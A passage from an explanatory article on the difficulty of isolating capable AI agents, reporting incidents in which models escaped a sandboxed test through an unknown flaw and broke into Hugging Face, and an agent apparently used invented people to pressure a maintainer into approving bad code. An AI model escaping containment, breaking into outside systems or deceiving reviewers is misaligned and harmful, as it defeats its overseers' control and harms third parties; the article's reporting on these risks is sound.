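Isolation is hard to get right, though. Anthropic's first incident happened in January, but nobody noticed the open connection until July. AISI switched off the internet for a later test of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error started both models further inside the simulated network than intended. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a properly isolated test by exploiting a previously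 unknown flaw and had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A capable agent is harder to sandbox than an install script, whose code is written beforehand, because the agent can read the error message and try again. AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring may become less reliable as models improve.

Security engineers don't expect any one barrier to hold, so they can answer this with more barriers, but only the agent's operator can add them. Gooding points out that the operator benefits from an agent's initiative, while the maintainer of an unrelated project may have to detect when that initiative has become an attack, without seeing the agent's task or reasoning. The maintainer in AISI's incident could reject bad code without seeing either, but he needed time to read it carefully while several invented people were telling him to approve it.
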